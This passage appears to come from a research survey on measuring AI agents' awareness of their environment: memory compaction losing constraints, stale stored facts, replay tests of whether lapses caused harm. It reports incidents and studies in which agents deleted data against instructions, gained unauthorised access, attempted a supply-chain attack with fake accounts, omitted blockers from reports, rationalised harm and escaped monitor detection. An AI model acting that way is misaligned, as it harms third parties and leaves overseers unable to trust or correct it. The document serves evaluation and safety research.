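All these scores concern the immediate result of one action. Endsley's third level also includes what other people and processes will do, and much later effects, such as the clean-up job deleting a backup hours after the agent schedules it. According to *WMLLM* (2026), earlier research found that language models often predict well over short horizons but less reliably over long ones. The tests above also cover fewer models than the tests of perception and comprehension, and the most detailed one uses three open-weight models in a single household simulation.

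To test projection over a longer period, a tester can copy the environment at a pause, ask the agent for forecasts one step, ten steps and several hours ahead, and run the copy to get the answers. In half of these tests, the tester should first give the agent the correct present facts, so that errors about the present do not count as errors of projection. If 90 percent of facts stay the same, an agent that always predicts no change will be right 90 percent of the time, so the tester should compare scores with that baseline and report accuracy separately for the facts that changed and those that didn't.

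## Testing summaries and stored memory

An agent can read every result correctly and still lose some of what it learned when the task's history no longer fits in the context window. The harness then compacts the history, and the agent may also rely on its own notes or on a store that it searches as needed. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction leaves out no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. The agent has to find that information again or work without it.

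### Where a fact can go missing

In compaction, a model usually writes a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's instruction, which lists what to include: progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps and any critical data. The model therefore has to guess which data will be critical later. It may also see less than the agent did. By default, Pi, an open-source coding harness, doesn't show the summariser the agent's earlier reasoning (Woolford and Suzuki, *Wait...what was I doing?*, 2026).

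An agent's notes and memory stores can outlast a session. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) describes a store as a loop in which the agent extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update, delete or keep entries, and later retrieves some of them to answer a question. The output of each step looks normal even when it is wrong.

The table shows how an agent could lose billing's port, 8081, in the migration example.

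| Step | Summary | Notes file | Searchable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The model leaves out the port or writes 8080 | The agent never records the port | The extraction step skips the port |
| Keeping | The next summary, which the model writes from this one, drops the port | The agent overwrites the entry while tidying up | An update deletes the wrong entry |
| Retrieving | The agent overlooks the port in a long summary | The agent doesn't open the file | The search returns mail's port instead |

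### Asking before, after and in a new session

To find out what an agent loses, a tester can put the same queries to it at three moments:

1. Save the run just before compaction and ask the queries in branches.
2. Let compaction run on the original save and ask the queries again in new branches.
3. Start a new session, in which the agent has only its instructions and its notes or store, and ask once more.

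The environment should not change during the test, so that the correct answers stay the same. Live look-ups should be off, because the aim is to test the agent's records.

The queries must also stay out of the history that the model summarises. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, reduced short texts to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences needed for one known question. Compared with deleting sentences at random, this raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points but made no detectable difference to other questions about the same text. On recorded agent runs, however, it did help with later questions. A summariser that has seen the test questions could still score far better on them than on questions it didn't expect.

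Testing one compaction is not enough, because a model may write a different summary each time. Woolford and Suzuki froze a coding session just before its first compaction and continued it many times. By then the agent had decided how to build what the user wanted but had not started. It stuck to that plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary. With their own method, which keeps all the visible messages word for word and lets the agent search the rest, it stuck to the plan in 24 of 35. The runs without compaction are an essential control because they show that the agent would not have changed its mind anyway. In the original session, the agent had abandoned its plan after compaction, so these rates do not measure how often that happens in general.

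Suppose a tester asks the migration agent about 20 facts and gets these invented results:

| Moment | What the agent can use | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Just before compaction | Full transcript | 19 of 20 |
| Just after compaction | Summary and latest messages | 13 of 20 |
| New session | Its notes, which it has to search | 11 of 20 |

The agent had one fact wrong before compaction, so that error is not a memory failure. It lost six other facts after compaction. Five of these losses are errors in writing the summary, which omits four of the facts and gives the wrong value for the fifth. The summary states the sixth correctly, so the agent overlooked or misused it.

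In the new session, the agent is wrong about eight facts that it once knew. The tester compares saved copies of the notes:

- Three facts were never correct in the notes (writing).
- Two were correct in an earlier copy but not in the latest one (keeping).
- Two are correct in the latest copy, but the agent's search did not return them (retrieving).
- One came back from the search, and the agent still answered wrongly (using).

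Better search could therefore fix only two of the eight errors. Telling the agent more clearly what to write down could fix up to three.

Checking each entry in a large store by hand takes too long. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, instead ask the same questions under three conditions: with the agent's normal memory, with a perfect search of its own store, and with the relevant passages from the original history. If accuracy were 50, 65 and 90 percent, retrieval errors would account for 15 points of lost accuracy, writing errors for 25, and errors in using the information for the last 10. Like a good real search, the perfect search also returns similar, competing facts without marking the right one. The method counts a fact that the agent stored and later deleted as a writing error, so a tester still needs the saved copies to distinguish facts that were never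 stored from those that were deleted.

The share of failures that begins at each stage varies widely between systems, so a tester can't assume that one agent's figures apply to another. *MemDoctor* (2026) traced the failures of a small system that remembers images and text, and found that 34 percent began when the system retrieved memories, 18 percent when it wrote them and 10 percent when it updated them. The rest arose when the model answered. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61 to 62 percent of the errors of three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the right memory.

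### Losing facts about the world

Losing facts often does little harm to a coding agent, because it can read them again. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made agents compact their history at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens during long programming and research tasks. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores mainly to the agents having most of their progress saved in files.

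Facts that exist only in the transcript are more easily lost. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 invented drug measurements into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked for 20 of them. It gave 8 correctly and reported that it did not have the other 12. The 8 are hard to explain, since 3,000 characters leave only one and a half per measurement. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right from a summary a fifth as long as the original. The model's report of what it had lost is the more useful finding, because an agent that detects a gap can look for the missing facts. A tester should therefore count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

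A summary can also add unsupported information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that agents wrote while using AppWorld's simulated apps. A model judged whether any tool output or earlier summary supported each entry. Only 3.4 percent of exact identifiers lacked support, compared with 67.7 percent of open to-dos. A to-do that correctly restated the user's request would also count as unsupported, but some unsupported to-dos were wrong. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The to-do in the summary was to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note.

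In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the agent's summary. Agents in successful runs follow their summaries too, so this count alone does not show that the summaries caused the failures. Deleting the unsupported entries at each compaction provides stronger evidence, because it raised the share of tasks that the agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

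### Losing instructions and permissions

A lost instruction is usually more dangerous than a lost fact. The migration agent can look up billing's port in the settings if it forgets it. But if it forgets that it may copy billing's data only during the maintenance window, it won't find that rule in any file on the servers, and it has no reason to suspect that a rule is missing. It may even finish sooner and score just as well.

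Real coding sessions show this difference. Salle and colleagues checked whether the next summary included each of 269 constraints that users had given in 44 sessions. Overall, 19 percent were missing. The summaries dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

The losses can build up because each summary draws on the one before. In one of the benchmarks, the task prompt contained three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often, so some of the rise probably reflects its larger share of the later summaries. Salle and colleagues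 also found that agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not prompt them to start. Zahn and Chana saw a similar decline in a simulated project with 20 constraints, of which 91 percent survived one compaction, 62 percent survived two and 46 percent survived three.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower average survival rate, 17 percent. They inserted one constraint into about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation and summarised it using mainly small open-weight models. The 81 percent from real sessions is probably a better guide to coding agents, but it still means that each summary loses about one constraint in five.

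Wang and colleagues also tested what agents do after losing a constraint. They told an agent to suggest e-mails to delete but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted e-mails in 28 of these (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) where the summary kept it. Repeating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the constraint therefore explained a large part of the unapproved deletions, but not all of them.

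Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never e-mailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After aggressive compaction of that history, the models broke rules 30 percent of the time. To check the cause, Chen tested one of the models, GLM-5.1, on the same summary with and without the rule. It broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when the summary left the rule out, and in none when the summary included it.

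How often the agent broke rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time with its own summaries and 53 percent with a DeepSeek model's, so a tester should treat the summariser as a separate component. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, but had no effect when the rule was in the system message, which harnesses normally preserve.

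Summaries can also contain false permissions. Woolford and Suzuki cite earlier work in which agents' own summaries included approvals that no user had given, and the agents acted on them. The before-and-after test should therefore cover what the agent may do as well as what it may not. Asking "May you copy billing's data now?" reveals more than an open question such as "What conditions has the user set?" In another branch, the tester can then ask the agent to continue with billing outside the window and see whether it waits. The test also needs a control without the rule, because an agent may wait for the window anyway. In Chen's tests, models took the forbidden action in only 47 percent of cases when nobody had given them the rule.

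One remedy is to store constraints outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy them from each user message into a list, which the harness attached after every compaction. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints.

### A perfect memory of an old world

An agent can also keep everything it read and still be wrong, because the facts may have changed since. Most recall benchmarks give a model some facts and later ask for them back, so the right answer is whatever the model read. In a test of this kind by Zahn and Chana, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99 to 100 percent of questions correctly with up to 7,000 measurements in its prompt, but none of the measurements ever changed. Under the same scoring, the migration agent's answer of "db1" would count as correct even after a colleague had switched billing to db2.

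*When Nothing Announces the Change* gives the example of an assistant that uses a friend's phone number to look up their payment details, pays them and stores a note of the result. The number later passes to a different contact without notice. When the user asks for another payment, the assistant relies on its note instead of repeating the look-up and sends the money to a stranger. In the benchmark, the stored notes accurately recorded what the agents had seen. After the change, however, agents that reused stored answers without checking gave the old answer in every question-answering episode for which they had one. They also took 143 actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while agents with no memory took one.

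### STALE

Other changes leave evidence in the history, but the agent has to work out what that evidence implies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios about a user's everyday life. In one, the user says they enjoy cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg, but nobody says that the user has stopped cycling. The two statements appear among unrelated conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

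In some scenarios, the new statement concerns the same thing as the old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the others, a change in one thing affects another, as with the leg and the cycling. Each scenario has three queries, 1,200 in all:

- **Noticing:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Rejecting:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
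- **Acting:** can you suggest a commute for this week?

A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders 95.8 percent of the time. Each cell gives the percentage correct for direct changes, then for knock-on changes.

| System | Noticing | Rejecting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
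| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
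| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMem (Chao and colleagues) | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The last six rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform with a current one. Newer models have also replaced most of the models in the other rows.

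The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 92 percent of direct changes when asked about them, but when a question contained an outdated assumption, it rejected the assumption only 30 percent of the time. A tester who asked only the first kind of question would greatly overestimate how well the agent handles mistaken users.

LightMem's errors of this kind came mainly from how it kept its memory, a fault that a test of retrieval alone would miss. For the first two kinds of query, it retrieved the new statement 77.5 percent of the time. Even then, it failed 56 percent of the noticing queries and 99 percent of the rejecting ones. When a new statement came in, LightMem often found the old one too, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked first in later searches.

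When new information arrives, CUPMem marks each related old entry as still valid, needing replacement, out of date or uncertain, and then answers only from the entries marked valid. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. But CUPMem scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the acting queries, so correctly marking a fact as outdated did not guarantee sensible advice.

STALE has two weaknesses as a measure of whether an agent's picture is current. All 400 scenarios contain a change, so a system that doubted every old belief would do well on the queries that test whether it notices changes and rejects outdated beliefs. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the expected conclusion is that the user has moved, although the user could be on holiday.

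### What a recall test needs to add

To test whether an agent knows the current state, a recall test needs some facts that change after the agent stores them and some that stay the same, as controls. Answers need to be scored against what is true when the agent gives them. Zhu and colleagues include such controls and word the questions about them the same way as the questions about changed facts.

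Asking separately about the past and the present shows whether an agent has forgotten something or failed to update. In the migration example, the tester can ask which database the billing settings pointed to at step 12 and which they point to now. An agent that answers "db1" to both questions remembers the old setting but has missed the change. If it can't recall the old setting but answers "db2" to the second question, it has forgotten only the history, which it may not need for the migration.

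The change to db2 was silent, so the second question is fair only if the agent can check the settings or give a probability. For changes that left evidence in the history, the tester should also include a request that assumes the old value and a task that depends on the new one, as Chao and colleagues do.

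## Judging whether a lapse caused harm

Most wrong beliefs about hidden facts do no damage. If the migration agent misremembers billing's port, its first connection fails and it looks the number up. But if it wrongly believes that billing has stopped on the old server, it may start a second copy and corrupt the data. Both are lapses, because the agent is wrong about a fact that matters to the task although it had the means to be right. Anyone who treats lapses as a safety problem needs to work out which ones cause harm, as accident investigators do with human lapses.

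### Pilots, operators and controllers

In 1996 Debra Jones and Mica Endsley classified the situation awareness errors in incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They placed 76.3 percent of the errors at Level 1, 20.3 percent at Level 2 and 3.4 percent at Level 3. In the largest group, about 35 percent of all errors, the information was available but the person did not attend to it. Level 1 also covers information that nobody supplied and information that the person took in and then forgot, so the 76.3 percent combines several faults.

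These shares are a poor guide to danger. People file the reports voluntarily and describe their own mistakes from memory, and a pilot can recognise a missed altitude more easily than a forecast they never thought to make. The reports also concern things that went wrong, because people rarely report overlooking a reading when nothing happened.

Leaving out harmless cases is just as much of a problem when studying agents. Suppose 60 percent of an agent's harmful runs contain a lapse. If 60 percent of its harmless runs do too, lapses don't help predict harm. But if only 30 percent of all runs contain a lapse, and 2 percent of all runs end in harm, then 4 percent of the runs with a lapse are harmful, compared with about 1.1 percent of the others.

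Official investigations of single accidents give more detail. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve the command to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve. Other evidence suggested that the valve was open, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond it, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an earlier leak.

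The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge reading made them think the system was too full. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have remained fairly insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. It criticised their actions, but also their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. The light showed only that a command had been sent, not that it had been carried out. Gupta's coding agent similarly treated its command to create a folder as proof that the folder existed.

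On the evening of 1 February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles International Airport told a small SkyWest commuter plane to wait on a runway, then cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. The 737 hit the smaller plane, killing all 12 people on it and more than 20 of its own passengers and crew. In the minutes between the two instructions, the controller was trying to reach an aircraft that had left her radio frequency. She had also mistaken another commuter plane, on a taxiway, for the SkyWest one. The tower's ground radar was out of service.

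The National Transportation Safety Board found that the controller had failed to stay aware of the traffic. But its statement of probable cause begins with the tower managers' failure to put enough backup procedures in place and the Federal Aviation Administration's weak oversight of those managers.

In both accidents, the people involved wanted a safe outcome. The controller almost certainly would not have cleared the 737 to land if she had remembered the plane on the runway. Much of the case for using situation awareness as a safety measure assumes that the operator wants a safe outcome, which may not be true of an AI agent.

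### The effect of knowing the outcome

Once investigators know how an accident ended, the clue that someone missed tends to look obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a little-known nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than those who had not, and were largely unaware that this had influenced them.

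Someone who opens an agent's transcript because it deleted a database is in the same position. A warning at step 41 stands out when the reader knows what happened at step 60, but the agent may have received 30 similar warnings that didn't indicate a problem. To reduce the bias, a tester can cut the transcript just before the harmful action and mix it with similar extracts from harmless runs. Reviewers who don't know which extracts led to harm then judge what a careful reader would have believed at the point where each one ends.

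The reviewers should state the agent's specific belief, the truth and the evidence the agent had at the time, to avoid the circular explanations that critics of situation awareness object to.

### Agents that acted on a false picture

Few incidents involving agents have records good enough for such an account. The account of Gupta's file loss depends on one user's report. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Andon Labs, is easier to check because the simulator holds the true state. In one run, an agent managing a vending machine treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When restocking failed, the agent decided the business had collapsed and later tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

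Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents with more serious consequences, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

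A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In the test, AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

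*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst of these. The model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack on one of them, submitting malicious code that would have reached the people who install the software. It also created several fake accounts to press the project's lead developer to accept the change. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

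| Case | What the agent took to be true | What was true | Evidence within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new subfolder existed | The command to create it had failed | A listing of the folder |
| Vending-Bench | The goods had arrived | They were still on their way | The stock in storage |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The systems were part of a simulation, as the instructions implied | They belonged to real organisations | Whatever the model saw of the real systems, against a false instruction |
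| AISI's incident | The maintainer was a character in the exercise | The maintainer was a real person with no connection to it | A public project that the model had found through its own search |

The rows differ in who was to blame for the model's false belief. In Anthropic's four incidents, the people running the test gave the model a false statement at the start, so its belief was reasonable at first and became a lapse only if later observations should have changed its mind. In AISI's incident, the model formed the false belief by itself. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this belief. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude. Mythos 5 took this as a sign of a planted target, although human developers who use a coding assistant have such files too. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the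 environment was artificial, although it was the correct date.

A false belief can also accompany harm without causing it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Afterwards, according to Lemkin, it wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Because this mistake came after the deletion, it could not have caused the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had not tried the restoration himself.

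### Replaying the run with the truth supplied

To check whether an agent's lapse caused harm, a tester can resume the run from before the harmful action, supply the true state and see whether the harm disappears. Investigators could not do this with the Los Angeles tower controller who forgot the SkyWest plane. The replays must use a copy of the environment or a simulator, since some of them will repeat the harm.

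1. Write down the suspected false belief, the true fact and the action that counts as harmful.
2. Resume a set of copies from the last save before that action without changing anything, and count how many repeat it.
3. Resume a second set with the true fact added, in a form in which the agent might have come across it. Leave out any advice about what to do.
4. Resume a third set with a true but irrelevant fact of similar length and prominence.
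5. In separate branches, ask the agent about the fact at the start of the replay and again just before the harmful action.

The second step is easy to skip, but the original harm may have been a rare accident. If only 2 of 100 unchanged replays repeat it, a single safe replay with the truth supplied proves nothing. Let $r_0$ be the rate of harm without the true fact and $r_1$ the rate with it. The share of the harm that the truth would have prevented is

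$$\frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0}.$$

In the earlier example, telling the agent that billing was still running cut the number of branches with a second copy from 40 of 50 to 5 of 50, so the share is 0.875. Assuming the information never turns a safe run into a harmful one, 0.875 is also the probability that a given harmful run would have ended safely had the agent known. Without that assumption, the probability is at least 0.875.

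About ten replays per set are enough to detect a fall from 80 to 10 percent. Detecting a fall from 10 to 2 percent with 80 percent power takes about 140 replays per set.

The starting point of the replay also affects the answer. An agent that has spent 50 steps preparing an action may carry on after getting the correct information, even if it would never have begun had it known earlier. Restarting from two or three earlier saves shows when the information would still have made a difference. The tester can also reverse the experiment by giving a false report to an agent that was going to act safely. If the harm then appears, the false belief was enough to cause it from that state.

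*When Nothing Announces the Change* does something similar for many tasks at once. When the agents' memory checked the facts behind each stored answer before reusing it, actions on the wrong target fell from 143 to 1. Outdated beliefs therefore caused nearly all of those errors.

### When the truth did not help

AISI ran such a replay on its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 compact the transcript from the point where it was about to submit the malicious change. The summary called real people "personas", so they replaced such wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet connection responded to the model's tool calls for up to 50 turns.

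The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16, and the attack rate did not fall. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so by the formula above the truth prevented none of the harm. With only 25 replays, the real rate could still be as low as about 86 percent.

They then added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. An explicit prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks that 16 statements of fact had not stopped. Still, 12 percent is a high rate for an action that the summary ruled out, although the model might have given more weight to an instruction in the user's own message.

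After about four additions, Mythos 5 gave the right answer more often than not when the researchers asked, saying that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the attack rate did not change, much as a small model in the file-lock experiment kept moving locked files despite an accurate table. A freeze probe at the start of the replay would have recorded an accurate picture and given no warning.

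That does not establish that the model knowingly attacked a real person in every run. In the replays with all 16 additions, the researchers also asked the model about the maintainer after each turn. As these replays went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, so in some runs the correction may have lost its effect before the attack. Also, depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with a continued attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

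Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". If so, the model believed that the maintainer was simulated because this made its plan acceptable, and correcting the belief would not remove the model's reason for holding it. Their evidence is that every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the convenient conclusion, and that Mythos 5 gave more such arguments than less capable models did.

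The first piece of evidence is incomplete. The maintainer was real, so reviewers looking for bad arguments may have been more lenient towards those that led to the correct answer. Matched cases with a planted character as the target would show whether the model also argues badly in the other direction. The researchers call their evidence about the cause relatively indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

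The replay has other limits. It began well into the attack, so it does not show whether the same facts would have stopped the model from choosing this target. The label "continuing to attack" also covers preparing to attack. Even the models that stopped usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and actions. A tester who asked only one of these questions would therefore have reached a conclusion about the other three models that attacked that depended on which question it was.

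### Not knowing and not saying

An agent can also do harm by leaving something out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such omissions "blocker deception".

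An omission is deceptive only if the agent knew about the obstacle. Suppose the migration agent reports that it has moved all three services but omits the permission error that kept billing on the old server. It may have overlooked the error, lost it in compaction, or known about it and chosen not to report it. In each case the user receives the same report and may switch off the old server.

A tester can separate these cases by saving the run just before the final report and branching from that point. In one set of branches, the agent answers the question "Did anything prevent you from completing a step?" In the other, it writes its report as usual. If, for example, the agent named the permission error in 92 of 100 branches when asked but mentioned it in only 55 of 100 reports, an inability to find the error in its transcript could not explain most of the omissions.

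However, the question may have prompted the agent to look again, so the 37-point gap does not prove that it was hiding anything. The same doubt applies to the reduction OpenAI obtained with added instructions, because telling a model to report obstacles may also make it search for them. The agent's actions before it reports are stronger evidence. An agent that writes a replacement for a missing file, with made-up contents, has clearly registered that the file was missing. If it then reports that it used the original, a false picture cannot explain the report.

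The tester needs control runs without any obstacle, because otherwise an agent that adds "some steps may have failed" to every report would look candid. The tester should count a mention of an obstacle only if it identifies the right one.

Such omissions do not lower a lapse score. An agent that knows about every obstacle but mentions none of them gets a perfect score on a freeze probe, even though its user's picture of the system is wrong.

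### How far a lapse score measures safety

A lapse score is most useful as a safety measure when the agent would act well if it knew the facts. The deaths in Los Angeles and the wrong payments in *When Nothing Announces the Change* are such cases. Mythos 5's behaviour in the replay is not, and neither is an agent breaking a rule because compaction removed the rule from its context, since that agent may be right about every fact on the servers.

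An accurate picture also helps an agent that is pursuing something harmful. In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also analysed why models did not try in the other cases.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
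|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its main stated reason was that an attack would not work. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on its planned route because it couldn't get a working e-mail address or create a GitHub account. A model that stops for such reasons might go further if it knew better which routes were open. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

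A simple model shows how the two effects of accuracy can work against each other. Suppose an agent pursues a harmful plan in a fraction $q$ of its runs, and that the plan succeeds with a probability equal to the accuracy of its picture, $a$. In its other runs it means well, but one in ten of its false pictures leads to an accident. The total rate of harm is

$$H = qa + 0.1(1 - q)(1 - a).$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, raising accuracy from 70 to 90 percent lowers the rate of harm from 3.7 to 1.9 percent. If $q$ is 20 percent, the same improvement raises the rate from 16.4 to 18.8 percent. Better accuracy increases harm once $q$ is above about 9 percent. These figures are invented, and the model treats every harm as equally serious, although a deliberate attack could be much worse than an accident. They still illustrate why two agents with the same lapse score can pose very different risks.

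Better knowledge of its own circumstances can also make an agent look safer than it is. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in the broader test, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they would behave as intended). This means Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were made up for the simulation, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

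False beliefs can also hide a problem from the people watching. Anthropic analysed one of its own incidents and found that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Investigators can then stop too early once they conclude that the model thought it was in a simulation, as crash investigators can when they conclude that the crew lost situation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated.

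A tester who reports a lapse score as a safety result should therefore also report $r_1$, the rate of harm when the agent has the true facts. Better memory, clearer notices and more frequent checks can reduce only the difference between $r_0$ and $r_1$. Reducing $r_1$ itself requires changing how the agent chooses its actions or limiting what it can do.

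## Deciding when the agent should check again

Test results can help a developer decide when an agent should recheck a fact before acting on it. In the invented results for the migration example, the agent was wrong about 5 percent of the facts that had not changed, 30 percent of those it had changed itself and 55 percent of those an announced event had changed. If a mistake takes ten minutes to undo, acting without a check loses an average of 0.5 minutes for an unchanged fact, 3 minutes for one the agent changed and 5.5 minutes for one an event changed. If a check takes one minute, the agent should therefore recheck facts that it or an event has changed and act on the rest without checking.

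This assumes that the agent acts on the beliefs it reports and that it reads the result of a check correctly.

Each check takes an agent time and a tool call, and lengthens the transcript. If the migration agent rechecked all twelve facts before each of its next 20 actions, it would make 240 look-ups, and most of them could not affect what it did next. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), citing work from the 1950s and 1960s, makes the standard point that a free observation never has negative value for a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. That point doesn't show that an agent should check everything, because its checks aren't free.

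According to *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a check is worthwhile only when it can change the agent's next action. The paper's method stops checking once further checks are not worth their cost. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, the method cut the cost of checking by 33.9 percent compared with a fixed policy, and the agent still went ahead as often when it was safe.

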